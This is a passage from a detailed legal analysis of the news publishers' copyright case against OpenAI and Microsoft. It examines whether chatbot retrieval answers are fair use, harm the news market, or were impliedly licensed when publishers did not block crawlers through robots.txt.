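The Office thought RAG "less likely to be transformative" when its purpose is to summarize or abridge the works it retrieves, such as news articles, rather than provide hyperlinks. It cited the Alliance's 2024 letter when it noted that retrieval was a particular concern for news organizations. The Alliance can reasonably say that the Office accepted much of its argument about purpose.

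That support is limited, because the Office left room for some RAG to be transformative and Stein does not have to follow its advice. The Office's conclusion about summaries is only one sentence long, with a footnote citing Comline, in which the court called the abstracts "not in the least 'transformative'". But many of the other cases in the footnote are about exact copies, as in Meltwater, or fiction, as in the cases about a book with detailed plots of *Twin Peaks* and a set of shortened novels. They are of limited help in judging an answer that takes only facts from published news.

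The Office's contrast between summaries and hyperlinks also leaves out answers that contain both, as OpenAI says Browse's do. Stein might look at how people use the links, as Cote did. The answer works partly as a guide to the article if users often open it, but if they almost never do, the link is more like a citation.

### Three answers about the library

The two sides' tests are easier to compare using an invented article. Suppose the local newspaper's 700-word story about the Elm Street library begins with this paragraph:

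> Council members voted five to two on Tuesday to close the Elm Street library on June 30, which the town says will save $410,000 a year. The branch had survived two floods and a fire. Ruth Abel, who ran the children's desk for 31 years, wept in the front row as the mayor read out the result. "They counted the books," she said. "Nobody counted the children." The two dissenters had asked for a one-year delay.

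The table shows three possible chatbot answers to a resident who asks whether the library is closing. OpenAI's test is whether the answer gives the user any of the reporter's protected expression, while the publishers ask whether the company copied the article to serve the same purpose as the article.

| Answer | OpenAI's test | The publishers' test |
|---|---|---|
| Bare facts: "Yes. The council voted 5–2 on Tuesday to close the branch on June 30. The town expects to save $410,000 a year." A link to the story follows. | Fair, because the user gets only facts | Not fair, because the answer delivers the news and the company copied the story to write it |
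| Close paraphrase: "The library survived a fire and two floods, but not this week's council meeting. Members voted 5–2 to shut it on June 30, saving $410,000 annually. Ruth Abel, a children's librarian for 31 years, cried in the front row while the mayor announced the outcome. The two opponents had wanted to wait a year." | Doubtful, because the reporter's opening and order remain | Not fair, because the answer retells the story |
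| Quoted passages: "Yes. The newspaper reports that the library 'outlived two floods and a fire. It did not outlive Tuesday's council meeting.' It also reports that 'Ruth Abel, who ran the children's desk for 31 years, wept in the front row as the mayor read out the result.'" | Doubtful, because the user sees the reporter's sentences | Not fair, because the answer delivers parts of the story itself |

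The two tests differ most when an answer gives only the bare facts. The two-sentence answer almost certainly doesn't infringe by itself, since another reporter could have written the same sentences from notes. The newspaper would have to base its claim on the internal copy, and Stein would have to choose between the reasoning in Google Books and the reasoning in Texaco. OpenAI seems to have the better argument, because the Second Circuit has said that Google could answer a factual question from a book it had copied. If Stein adopted the publishers' test, even a one-word answer could require a license whenever the system had to fetch an article to write it.

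The paraphrase is much harder for OpenAI to defend. The floods, the fire and the tears are facts, but the reporter chose to begin by contrasting the disasters with the meeting, and the answer keeps that contrast and presents the details in nearly the same order. A judge might decide that one clever opening is too little to protect in a paragraph this short. But if the chatbot paraphrased the rest of the story the same way, the result would closely resemble one of Comline's abstracts.

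Quoting the article is more honest about the source, but crediting the newspaper is not a substitute for its permission. A critic who found the reporter sentimental would have a good reason to quote the same sentences. Someone asking whether the library will close doesn't need the reporter's exact words. The newspaper would have a weaker claim if the chatbot had quoted only Abel's remark about the children, because those words are Abel's.

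OpenAI's described limit on words from each source would restrain the quoted answer but might have little effect on the paraphrase, which keeps the structure but replaces most of the reporter's words. A better safeguard for paraphrase would be an instruction to answer the question directly and leave out details the user didn't ask for.

### How much of the article counts

On the third fair use factor, OpenAI again relies on what users see. It quotes Leval's view that courts should look mainly at the amount "made accessible to a public for which it may serve as a competing substitute". But that test also depends on whether the visible part can replace the original, and a small part of a short article may be enough.

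The quoted answer about the library uses 35 of the reporter's words, or 5 percent of the 700-word story. Three Google Books snippets might contain about 90 words, or 0.1 percent of a 300-page book with 240 words per page. Meltwater's two excerpts would total roughly 75 words, or about a tenth of a story as long as the library one. By this rough measure, even a brief quotation from a news article is closer to what Meltwater took than to what Google showed.

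Courts also consider how important the copied part is to the original. The AP told Cote that its reporters try to put the heart of a story in the opening, and she found that Meltwater usually gave customers the essence of the article. A chatbot's answer will often contain the same information, because that is what people ask about. But the essence of a news story is mostly facts, which copyright does not protect. The argument is therefore strong against a service that copies the opening word for word, and much weaker against one that reports the result of a vote in its own words.

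Some of the internal copies might be too brief to count. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), the Second Circuit found that a system did not make a copy in the legal sense when it held each small piece of a television program for no more than 1.2 seconds. The U.S. Copyright Office mentioned this decision in its discussion of retrieval, but noted that many chatbots save the results so that users can ask follow-up questions. A page that OpenAI keeps for the rest of a conversation is much more likely to count as a copy. The exception for brief copies would help Microsoft even less, because Copilot can draw on copies already in Bing's index.

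The amount of text that users saw is also harder for Microsoft to defend. Copilot's answer reproduced the full Chicago Tribune story, so Microsoft can't describe it as a hidden copy used to extract facts, and nothing in Google Books supports showing users a whole article. The Daily News papers have a strong case on that answer. But to win judgment against Microsoft on grounding more generally, the publishers need evidence about the answers that did not repeat whole articles.

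## Whether the answers harm the market for news

A reader who got the whole Chicago Tribune story from Copilot had no need to open the Tribune's website. Most of the harm the publishers claim is less direct. They say that chatbots keep readers away from their sites, that AI companies avoid paying license fees, and that cheap machine-written articles crowd out real reporting. Judge Stein has to decide whether each of these harms has happened and whether it counts under the fourth fair use factor, because a newspaper can lose money to a chatbot without losing anything that copyright protects.

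### Which lost readers count

The publishers' experts say that ChatGPT replaces news content because it satisfies "user demand for information". OpenAI replies that nobody owns information. It quotes a 2004 Second Circuit decision, *NXIVM v. Ross Institute*, which limited the fourth fair use factor to the market for a plaintiff's "expression". It also relies on the Google Books decision for the rule that a sale lost because someone learned a fact does not count as market harm.

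Suppose 1,000 residents ask ChatGPT whether the Elm Street library is closing. Suppose also that 600 of them would otherwise never have looked it up, and 250 would have heard from a television station or a neighbor. The newspaper has then lost only the other 150 visits. If 120 of those 150 residents wanted only the result of the vote, OpenAI would say that at most 30 of the lost visits count as market harm, because only the other 30 residents would have read the reporter's account of the meeting but were satisfied with a paraphrase. The newspaper would still lose the advertising revenue from all 150 visits.

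The publishers can reply that the fourth factor also covers future harm. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), the Supreme Court told judges to consider what would happen if the defendant's conduct became widespread, so Stein can consider a future in which most people get their news from chatbots. OpenAI says in a footnote that copyright law still would not recognize the widespread use of facts as a harm.

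In its October filing, OpenAI also accused the publishers of confusing training with Browse, which lets ChatGPT discuss current news, according to PayAuthors. The distinction helps OpenAI defend training, because a model that can recount the 1951 pennant race takes few readers from today's paper. But it also makes Browse the product most likely to take them. The Justice Department's support may not extend to Browse. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler explains that the government wants courts to judge training separately from what the public sees, and the government's argument leaves room for claims about a use that substitutes for protected expression.

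### Goldfarb's study for OpenAI

OpenAI's main evidence on readers comes from Avi Goldfarb, an economist it hired as an expert. Goldfarb used data on individuals to see whether they visited the publishers' websites less as they adopted ChatGPT. He found no effect for the Times, the Daily News papers or Ziff Davis. He did not have enough individual data for the Center for Investigative Reporting or The Intercept, so he analyzed their overall web traffic and again found no effect.

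Following individuals is sensible because a newspaper's total traffic can fall for other reasons, such as Facebook showing fewer news links or an election ending. Those changes also affect people who don't use ChatGPT. If the people who adopt it keep reading the Times as much as everyone else does, ChatGPT is less likely to have caused a drop in traffic.

OpenAI acknowledges that the publishers' experts criticize the study but doesn't describe their criticisms. It responds that the experts offer no empirical analysis of their own showing that ChatGPT reduced traffic. That is a fair point, although OpenAI has the burden of proof. OpenAI's summary of the study also omits the number of people and the dates, which both affect how much weight the result deserves.

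The dates matter because ChatGPT could not browse the web when it was released. If most of the people in the data adopted it before they had Browse, Goldfarb mainly measured the effect of a chatbot that had no information about current events. The number of people matters because a small study can miss a real decline. People who adopt ChatGPT may also be spending more time online in general, which could hide a shift away from news sites. The study is about ChatGPT, so it gives little support to Microsoft, which has filed declarations from its own experts on economic and consumer questions.

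OpenAI's motion also quotes an admission by one of the publishers' experts about traffic to the Times, the Daily News papers and Ziff Davis since ChatGPT's release. In the public version, everything after the publishers' names is redacted, so the public can't tell whether traffic rose or fell.

### Why record subscriptions do not settle the question

OpenAI points out that the Times has more revenue and more subscribers than ever. The Times passed its goal of 12 million subscribers in 2025, and OpenAI says it should also meet its target of 15 million by the end of 2027. PPC Land reports that the Times's digital advertising revenue rose 20.7 percent to $114 million in the second quarter of 2026.

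These figures don't show that ChatGPT did no harm, because we have to compare them with what would have happened without it. If the Times has 12 million subscribers but would have had 12.5 million without the chatbots, they kept it from gaining another half a million, even in a record year. For the same reason, the publishers can't treat every decline as proof of harm. In August 2026 Ziff Davis wrote down the value of its health media business by $54.8 million as advertising revenue fell, but ChatGPT is only one of many possible causes.

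The Times's subscriber growth does help OpenAI's case. The Times set its target of 15 million subscribers in February 2022, nine months before the release of ChatGPT, so it is growing about as fast as it hoped to before it had to compete with chatbots. But the target was a goal rather than a prediction. The Times also sells games, recipes and sports coverage, and a subscription bought for the crossword is not good evidence of demand for news articles.

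The other publishers may be better tests of market harm, since they are smaller and depend on different kinds of income. OpenAI reports that Ziff Davis's revenue grew 3.5 percent in 2025, but the results for the Daily News papers' digital subscriptions and The Intercept's donations are redacted in the public version of its motion.

### What the publishers know about clicks

The publishers' most relevant evidence comes from Microsoft's own records on Copilot. According to PPC Land, Microsoft measured how often users clicked through to the websites of the Times, the Daily News papers and Ziff Davis, and found lower rates in Copilot than in ordinary Bing search. The public version of the publishers' brief blacks out the size of the difference.

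Judge Cote relied on click rates in the Meltwater case, so Stein has a precedent for taking them seriously. But a lower click rate doesn't necessarily mean fewer visits, because people may ask Copilot for things they would never have typed into Bing, such as rewriting an email, and those requests wouldn't be expected to produce clicks. The best comparison would be between click rates for the same news questions on Bing and Copilot.

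As evidence about ChatGPT, the publishers quote the chief executive of Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites. By his figures, Google fetched two pages in 2015 for each reader it referred to a website. In June 2025 Google's ratio had risen to 18 to 1, and OpenAI's was 1,500 to 1.

This ratio shows that publishers get very little traffic in exchange for the pages OpenAI takes, which weakens any claim that links in ChatGPT's answers make up for the visits ChatGPT replaces. But it is a poor measure of lost readers. If OpenAI collected twice as many pages to train its next model and sent the same number of visitors, the ratio would double even if no newspaper had lost a reader. The ratio may also undercount visits from ChatGPT's phone app, because apps often don't send websites the source of a visit.

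### Independent studies of news traffic

The independent study most like Goldfarb's also found no effect on news. *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior* (Padilla, Lam and colleagues, 2025) used desktop browsing records from 2,041 American households that adopted chatbots between December 2022 and December 2023. The study counted a household as an adopter once it had used a chatbot in three consecutive weeks, and compared adopters with households that had not yet adopted one.

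About 20 weeks after adoption, households made over 20 percent fewer searches on traditional search engines. They visited smaller websites less often, but their visits to the most popular ones did not fall. Their visits to news sites changed so little that Padilla and colleagues used them, along with visits to email and shopping sites, as a baseline for each household's normal activity.

But almost none of these chatbots could look anything up. They could explain photosynthesis but not last night's vote, so people still had to go elsewhere for news. We can therefore infer very little from the result about Browse or Copilot's grounding, and Padilla and colleagues expect chatbots to replace more searches as retrieval improves. Goldfarb's result would have the same limitation if his data came mostly from this period.

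More recent data look worse for newspapers, although it isn't clear that ChatGPT is the cause. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) compares estimated daily visits to 30 newspaper websites with visits to 100 large shopping sites. Relative to the shopping sites, newspaper traffic showed no statistically significant change in the six months after April 2023 or November 2023, but it fell by about 13 percent after August 2024, with a plausible range of roughly 8 to 18 percent.

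Most of the decline was in direct visits, as when someone types in a newspaper's address, while visits from search stayed fairly steady around August. The timing fits Google's AI summaries, which Google launched in May 2024 and expanded in August, but if the summaries had simply stopped people clicking on search results, visits from search should have fallen. The months after August also include Christmas shopping, which might make newspapers look worse compared with shops, and a presidential election, which might make them look better.

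Zhao and Berman also found that newspapers lost about 7 to 10 percent of their visits, depending on the estimate, after telling AI crawlers to stay away. Perhaps chatbots had been sending readers to those newspapers, or at least keeping their names familiar. If so, chatbots may help newspapers as well as hurt them, which would complicate the publishers' argument. But the effect was no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks, and most of the data came from before chatbots sent many readers to any website.

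Some of the lost visits may also have come from software. When Zhao and Berman looked only at human visitors, their estimate ranged from a fall of about 20 percent to a rise of about 2 percent. The result is statistically insignificant because that range includes zero, but it also includes a loss that would be serious for a newspaper. Goldfarb's finding of "no impact" is likewise convincing only to the extent that the range around it is narrow.

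### Google's summaries are a different product

The clearest evidence that AI answers reduce clicks comes from Google searches. The Pew Research Center studied the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. These adults clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits to a results page with an AI summary, and 15 percent of visits to one without. Columbia Journalism Review mentions the finding in its coverage of a lawsuit against Google by Penske Media, which publishes Rolling Stone and Variety.

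Google tends to show summaries for questions that a short answer can satisfy, and people might have clicked less on those results pages anyway. PPC Land cites an experiment that avoided this problem by randomly choosing who saw the summaries. It found that the summaries reduced clicks to publishers by 39.8 percent. A Google spokesperson told Columbia Journalism Review that the company still sends "billions of clicks to sites across the web" every day and that the summaries lead people to search more.

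This is good evidence that a written answer can replace a visit, but it does not show how many visits ChatGPT or Copilot replaces. Someone searching on Google sees the summary above a list of links and might well have clicked on one, but many people who open ChatGPT want help with homework or a cover letter and were never going to visit a newspaper's website. Google also handles far more searches, and it is not a defendant in this case.

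Research on other websites is mixed. Columbia Journalism Review describes a study in which Wikipedia lost visitors after ChatGPT's release, especially on articles that were similar to what ChatGPT would write. Padilla and colleagues found no significant effect on Wikipedia among the households they followed.

### License fees and the problem of circularity

The publishers can more easily show that AI companies sometimes pay for news than that the law counts the fees OpenAI and Microsoft did not pay as market harm. The leading case is *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, in which the Second Circuit considered eight articles from the *Journal of Catalysis* that one scientist at the oil company had photocopied for his files.

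Publishers did not usually sell single articles to researchers like those at Texaco. But they had set up the Copyright Clearance Center, which sold companies permission to photocopy from thousands of journals. The court decided that the fees Texaco had avoided were a real loss to the publishers. It counted lost fees only from "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed markets", which excludes purely hypothetical ones.

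Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented, partly because he thought the reasoning was circular. Texaco owed a fee only if its copying was not fair use, so the unpaid fee could not help prove that the copying was unfair. Without some limit, any copyright owner could defeat fair use by offering to sell a license, as a novelist could do for quotations in bad reviews.

The majority answered that the availability of a license does not decide the case by itself. It thought copying without permission was less fair when the copier had an easy way to pay than when it did not. This doesn't fully remove the circularity, but a judge can investigate whether the copier had an easy way to pay.

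In 2006, the Second Circuit limited when lost license fees count as market harm. In *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley*, a publisher had printed small images of Grateful Dead concert posters in an illustrated history of the band. The court found this use transformative and refused to count the lost license fees, although the posters' owner did sell licenses. A lost fee therefore counts for much less once a court has found the use transformative.

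Judges in AI cases have disagreed about whether lost licensing fees count as market harm. Judges Alsup and Chhabria refused to count lost fees for training because they considered training transformative. Judge Bibas, who ruled against Ross, did count the potential market for AI training data. For retrieval, much will depend on what Stein decides about purpose. Texaco becomes a strong precedent for the publishers if he thinks an answer about the council vote serves the same purpose as the newspaper's article, but the unpaid fees may matter little if he thinks Browse is a research tool with a new purpose.

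### The Copyright Alliance against Sag

Two of the October briefs take opposite sides on licensing. The Copyright Alliance argues that "robust" markets for AI training licenses exist and that harm to them counts against fair use. It cites Texaco and a list of deals in news, images and music. It also argues that training is not transformative, which it needs to do to avoid the rule in the Grateful Dead case.

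Sag cites that case and argues that copyright owners cannot control markets for transformative uses. Sag adds that taking a license to get access to material or avoid a lawsuit does not prove that a broader market exists, and that licensing at the scale of the internet is impossible.

Both briefs cite *Castle Rock v. Carol Publishing* (1998), a case about a book of trivia questions on the sitcom *Seinfeld*. The Second Circuit ruled against the book even though the show's owner had shown little interest in publishing one, which helps the Copyright Alliance. But the court also said that a copyright owner cannot keep others out of a market for transformative uses by selling licenses for them, which helps Sag. The briefs disagree more about whether AI training is transformative than about this rule.

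Sag's argument about scale is convincing for training, because a company that trains on billions of pages can't negotiate with everyone who wrote them, and most individual pages are worth almost nothing to it. The argument is much weaker for retrieval. When ChatGPT opens the newspaper's story about the library, OpenAI can tell which page it requested and could record a payment of a cent or two. Thousands of small newspapers would still be too many to negotiate with separately, but the Copyright Clearance Center solved that problem for journals.

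Technology is also making it easier for websites to charge AI companies. In a discussion published by The Capitol Forum, a speaker noted that Cloudflare had begun blocking AI crawlers by default. A website that can block crawlers that don't pay can sell access to its content, provided that AI companies don't get around the block. The same speaker mentioned reports that some companies were bypassing the voluntary standards that publishers use to control access.

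### What the current deals pay for

Sag's point about access is a good test of the deals, because AI companies buy several things at once. Four of the deals in the table appear in the Copyright Alliance's brief. People Inc., which publishes People and Food & Wine, announced the fifth.

| Deal | Date | Training | Live answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press and OpenAI | July 2023 | Yes, on part of the AP's text archive | Not the main purpose |
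| Axel Springer and OpenAI | December 2023 | Yes | Yes, summaries with links, including of paywalled articles |
| The New York Times and Amazon | May 2025 | Yes | Yes, summaries and short excerpts |
| Getty Images and Perplexity | October 2025 | Not the main purpose | Yes, images shown with credit |
| People Inc. and Microsoft | November 2025 | Not the main purpose | Yes, with payment for each use |

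The deal with People Inc. helps the publishers most on retrieval, because Microsoft agreed to pay for the kind of use it says is lawful without payment. Microsoft can reply that a contract gives it reliable access and a good relationship with a publisher, which a company may pay for without believing that copyright law requires it to.

The Axel Springer deal is similarly ambiguous. It gives OpenAI paywalled articles, which Browse could not ordinarily fetch. OpenAI was therefore paying partly for access, as Sag would point out, and perhaps partly for the right to summarize. A deal for articles that anyone could read for free would be much better evidence of a market for permission alone.

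In November 2026, while Stein was considering the motions, Apple reached agreements with more than 20 news organizations. The agreements show that large companies were still buying news, which helps the publishers argue that the market is at least "likely to be developed". They support the claim about retrieval more strongly if Apple is paying to use current articles in answers than if it is mainly paying for training or for access to paywalled articles.

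The lawsuits may have raised licensing fees. PPC Land argues that a ruling for fair use on training and grounding would remove the publishers' bargaining position, and Hendrix also expects the case to shape licensing markets. If they are right, today's fees partly reflect how likely AI companies think they are to lose in court, so it would be circular for a judge to treat the fees as proof that the companies should lose. The fees are strongest as evidence where the companies would probably keep paying even after winning, but those payments are mostly for access.

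The fees are also small compared with the cost of reporting. The Times spends nearly $2 billion a year to produce about half a million works, according to PPC Land. The $20 million a year that Amazon reportedly pays is about 1 percent of that, or $40 for each new work. A ruling that required licenses would give publishers another source of income, but at these prices the income would not replace subscriptions or advertising.

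### A market full of machine-written news

The publishers' last claim is that AI has produced a flood of "pink slime", their name for low-quality articles on websites that pose as local newspapers. This claim doesn't depend on anyone reading a chatbot's answer in place of a particular article. In September 2025 the publishers asked the court to make OpenAI disclose how such sites use its models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Newspapers Demand OpenAI Disclose ChatGPT Use For 'Pink Slime'* (2025).

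PPC Land reports that the publishers calculate that generating one million 500-word articles would cost about $6,800 at OpenAI's published prices. That is less than a cent per article, while the Times spends an average of about $4,000 on each of its works. As an example, the publishers cite Prism News, which they say runs 200 AI-generated publications with four employees.

Under the legal theory of market dilution, a company can harm the market for a work by copying it to build a machine that produces vast numbers of competing works, even if none of them resembles the original. Judge Chhabria supported the theory in *Kadrey*, although the plaintiffs had no evidence for it, and suggested that news might be especially vulnerable. Judge Alsup rejected it in *Bartz*, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to competing books. The Copyright Office accepted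 the theory in its 2025 draft report but acknowledged that the issue was new.

In its motion in the authors' case, OpenAI (2026) argues that the law does not recognize dilution as a harm. Rijo reports that several of the outside briefs also attack the theory. Sag calls it speculative and says that individual copyrights are a poor fit for a collective harm. A newspaper can sue over its own article, but it would struggle to show that this article, out of the billions of pages in the training data, made the competing AI output possible. Sag accepts that more indirect kinds of substitution might count in some circumstances.

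The publishers have made this harder to prove by arguing that OpenAI did not need news articles to train its models. If a model could also have learned to write passable news without them, pink slime would have appeared anyway, and the copying did not cause it. The publishers would have to show that training on real journalism made the imitations much more convincing.

The publishers also need evidence that the imitations take readers or revenue from them. The low cost of producing articles explains why someone might publish a million of them, but it doesn't show that anyone reads them. Even unread articles can earn money from automated advertising systems, which place ads on thousands of sites without a person checking each one. A publisher could try to measure how much of that money used to go to newspapers, but the published accounts of the motions don't give a figure.

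A pink slime site can also use a chatbot more directly, by giving it a link to a newspaper's latest story and asking for a new version. The publishers list several tools that outside developers have built on ChatGPT, including one called Article Reader that summarizes paywalled articles from a link. If someone rewrote and published the library story this way, the newspaper would not need the theory of dilution, because it could compare the two articles to show that its story had been copied.

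## Whether publishers who did not block the crawlers gave consent

OpenAI has a fallback argument in case Stein decides that Browse is not fair use. It argues that its copying was "at the very least, impliedly licensed", because publishers who left their sites open to its software had agreed to the copying by their conduct. OpenAI has to prove that this license existed because it is the one claiming it.

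### How a website refuses a crawler

Software that visits a website usually gives a name, called a user agent, with each request. In robots.txt, a short public file, the site's owner can list these names and the pages each one may fetch. A newspaper that wanted to refuse OpenAI's training crawler but still appear in ChatGPT's search results could publish these four lines, based on an example from Search Engine World:

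```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /
```

The slash stands for every page on the site. OpenAI's license argument mostly concerns a third program, ChatGPT-User, which the four lines above don't mention. This program opens a page when that is needed to answer a user's question.

Obeying a site's robots.txt file is voluntary. The *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (2022), published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, describes the file's rules as ones that crawlers "are requested to honor" and "not a form of access authorization". A site owner can refuse more firmly by setting the server to reject requests from a crawler's name or internet address. OpenAI publishes its bots' addresses so that owners can do this.

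Ziff Davis claimed that OpenAI had illegally circumvented an access control by ignoring the publisher's robots.txt instructions. Stein (2025), in *Opinion & Order*, dismissed that claim, writing that a robots.txt file controls access no more than a "keep off the grass" sign does. He was applying a law about digital locks and did not decide whether anyone had consented to copying. But the comparison is awkward for OpenAI, because the lack of a sign does not give anyone permission to run a business on the lawn. OpenAI can reply that publishers, unlike most lawn owners, want strangers to visit.

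### What OpenAI infers from silence

OpenAI announced ChatGPT-User in March 2023 and said it would obey robots.txt. Times employees discussed the announcement on April 1, nine days later, according to PPC Land, but the Times waited nearly a year to block the program. OpenAI argues that the publishers knew about its software, knew how to refuse it and chose not to, so it was entitled to infer that they consented.

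The argument that these publishers consented relies mainly on two decisions about search engines. In *Field v. Google* (2006), a lawyer, Blake Field, had posted 51 of his writings on his own website. Google stored copies, which users could open through a "cached" link. Field knew he could prevent this by adding a "noarchive" tag to his pages, but he did not. A judge in Nevada found that he had given Google an implied license and that he had set out to manufacture a lawsuit. In *Parker v. Yahoo!* (2008), a judge in Pennsylvania reached a similar result for a writer who had posted his work online for free and knew how to opt out.

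These decisions support the view that silence can amount to permission when the owner knows what will happen. They don't bind Stein, and their facts are more favorable to the copier, since neither writer had tried to sell the search engine a license. The Times says in its complaint that it contacted OpenAI and Microsoft in April 2023 to raise its concerns about intellectual property and explore a deal. If OpenAI knew within weeks of its announcement that the Times wanted to negotiate, it had little reason to think that the Times was willing to give its articles away.

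OpenAI also points to custom, saying that search engines and other services have copied the web on this basis for decades and that the News Plaintiffs use scrapers themselves. But publishers accepted search crawlers largely because search engines sent them readers, and in early 2023 there was no established custom for chatbots that answer users' questions themselves.

On inferring consent, OpenAI quotes *De Forest Radio v. United States* (1927), a Supreme Court patent case. In that case, a telephone company told the government that it would not interfere with the manufacture of radio tubes and supplied drawings to help, which is much more than leaving a text file unchanged. In *SmithKline Beecham v. Watson* (2000), the Second Circuit observed that courts had found implied licenses only in narrow circumstances, where one party created a work at another's request and handed it over to be copied.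 OpenAI will need Stein to take a broader view of implied licenses.

### How the publishers objected

The publishers reply that copyright is not an "opt out" regime, according to PayAuthors, and that they objected through their terms of use, by blocking bots and by suing. They are right that an owner doesn't ordinarily have to ask people not to copy, but an owner with no duty to object can still consent, so this point doesn't fully answer OpenAI.

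The evidence of actual objections is therefore more important. A search company in 2006 could plausibly say that its crawler couldn't understand a page of legal terms, but that excuse is less convincing from a company that sells software able to read and summarize them. The terms help the publishers most if they already prohibited this kind of use when Browse fetched the articles, so Stein would need to check what each site's terms said then.

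The dates of the blocks are only partly public. The table compares them with the dates of the lawsuits.

| Publisher | Block on OpenAI's browsing software | Server-level block | Lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | Nearly a year after the March 2023 announcement | April 2024 | December 27, 2023 |
| The Intercept | January 2024 | Redacted | February 28, 2024 |
| Daily News papers | Redacted | Redacted | April 30, 2024 |
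| Center for Investigative Reporting | Redacted | Redacted | June 27, 2024 |
| Ziff Davis | Redacted | Redacted | April 24, 2025 |

OpenAI could make more of the Times's decision to block GPTBot, the training crawler, within weeks of its launch in August 2023. A publisher that blocks the training crawler but not the browsing software appears to have chosen to allow browsing. The Times could reply that Browse was unavailable that August, because OpenAI had switched it off in early July after finding that it sometimes displayed the full text of a page.

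OpenAI also cites Reuters Institute research showing that 48 percent of the most widely used news sites in ten countries were blocking its crawlers by the end of 2023. This shows that blocking was practical. But it also means OpenAI knew how many publishers objected, which makes it riskier to treat the others' silence as consent.

### Robots.txt in the Meltwater case

In the Meltwater case, the monitoring service argued that it had an implied license because the AP had not used robots.txt to block its crawlers. Judge Cote rejected that argument. She assumed that robots.txt did not distinguish between uses of a page, so a publisher that welcomed search engines could not be presumed to welcome everyone else. She also thought the defense would wrongly make copyright owners responsible for preventing unauthorized copying, when the copier should have to show that it had permission.

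OpenAI responds in a footnote that Meltwater had offered no expert testimony about robots.txt and that Cote's assumption was wrong. OpenAI gives its programs separate names so that publishers can say which uses they allow, as she suggested. This is a good answer to her first objection, because a newspaper could have refused ChatGPT-User in 2023 without disappearing from Google.

It does not answer her second objection. If OpenAI is right, a publisher has to follow every AI company's announcements and add each new crawler to its robots.txt file, or risk licensing its articles by accident. The New York Times has staff who can do that, but a weekly paper might not.

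The two uses are also less separate than the crawlers' names suggest. OpenAI tells website owners that if they allow both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, it may use a single crawl for both training and search.

### Which copies the license could cover

OpenAI claims this license only for Browse, and only for copies made before a publisher blocked it, so the argument doesn't cover training. It also can't easily cover copies made before the March 2023 announcement, because publishers didn't yet know about the program and couldn't refuse it.

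The license might also end before the publisher blocks the software. In *Parker*, the judge let the writer's claim proceed over copies that the search engines displayed after he sued, because a lawsuit can withdraw permission that nobody paid for. On that view, the Times withdrew any license by December 27, 2023, when it sued, about nine months after OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI had switched Browse off for almost three of those months. Ziff Davis didn't sue until April 2025, so its license could have lasted up to two years, depending on when it blocked the software.

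These limits may hurt OpenAI less than they appear to. Once the Times's server began rejecting the ChatGPT-User program, Browse should no longer have been able to use it to fetch Times pages. Browse may therefore have taken most of the pages it got directly from the Times before the block, when OpenAI says it had permission.

The defense applies poorly to the Bing snippets, which by OpenAI's count make up most of the alleged copies. Blocking ChatGPT-User would not have stopped these snippets, so a publisher's failure to block it is not evidence of whether the publisher agreed to them. OpenAI would have to argue that a publisher who let Microsoft's crawler list its pages in Bing also agreed to let Microsoft pass snippets to ChatGPT.

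Microsoft made a related claim about Copilot, MLex reported, that publishers could opt out of grounding. At first, they could not do so without leaving Bing's search results. Microsoft launched Bing Chat in February 2023 but did not tell website owners until September that they could keep their pages out of its answers and still appear in search. They could do this with the "noarchive" tag, the tag Field had left out. It is hard to infer consent from a publisher's decision to stay in Bing's search results before then.

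Even if OpenAI had a valid license, it would still need to show that the license covered close paraphrases and long quotations. A publisher who lets a program read a page has not necessarily agreed to let a chatbot retell the whole story to its users.

### Copies that a block does not reach

Blocking a crawler doesn't remove copies that others already have. In its *Letter to Common Crawl* (April 29, 2026), the News/Media Alliance acknowledged that Common Crawl, whose web archive OpenAI used for training, had promised not to crawl sites with properly configured robots.txt files. But the Alliance complained that Common Crawl was still distributing articles it had collected earlier, and that some Alliance members had been asking it to remove theirs for more than two and a half years.

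The Alliance asked Common Crawl to remove articles on request, prohibit AI companies from using the archive and give the publishers' contact details to anyone who wanted a license. It attached a long list of websites to add to Common Crawl's opt-out registry, from CNN's to that of a newspaper in Sleepy Eye, Minnesota. It also calculated that more than 60 percent of Common Crawl's donations in 2024 came from donors closely tied to AI companies or data brokers. The Alliance wants AI companies to buy licenses, so it has an interest in closing a free source of articles.

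Digital Content Next, another publishers' trade group, sent its own demand to Common Crawl in June (Tobitt, 2026, *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*). Common Crawl's director, Rich Skrenta, has denied misleading publishers. He says that it starts removing articles promptly, but that the archive's design makes removal slow. He also denies that its crawler goes behind paywalls. According to PPC Land, the archive can still contain paywalled articles because some sites send the full text and rely on code in the reader's browser to hide it, and Common Crawl's software doesn't run that code.

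The Alliance wrote in its letter that no copyright holder has to opt out, and then submitted opt-outs for its members. That is a reasonable precaution when a court might treat silence as consent. OpenAI could still cite the opt-outs as evidence that opting out is how publishers normally refuse.

According to PPC Land's account of the publishers' brief, OpenAI also obtained a research collection of more than 1.8 million Times articles published from 1987 to 2007. The collection's written license allowed only noncommercial work on language. A robots.txt file could not have affected that copy, and the express restriction makes it hard to infer a broader permission.

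Both examples concern training, but syndicated articles raise a similar problem for live answers. Suppose the local newspaper blocks ChatGPT-User but lets a regional news site republish its story about the Elm Street library. If the regional site doesn't block OpenAI's software, ChatGPT can read the story there. The regional site's choice shouldn't count as the newspaper's consent unless the newspaper had allowed the site to license the story to others. The AP has the same problem on a much larger scale, because it sells its stories to news organizations that control their own robots.txt files.

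### Crawlers that ignore the file

TollBit, a company that helps websites charge AI bots for access, measured how often bots fetched forbidden pages in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's ChatGPT-User bot fetched such pages on nearly half of the European sites whose robots.txt files specifically refused it, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot*. TollBit benefits if publishers think robots.txt is not enough. Its figure also counts sites rather than visits, so a site where the bot fetched one forbidden page counts the same as one where it fetched thousands.

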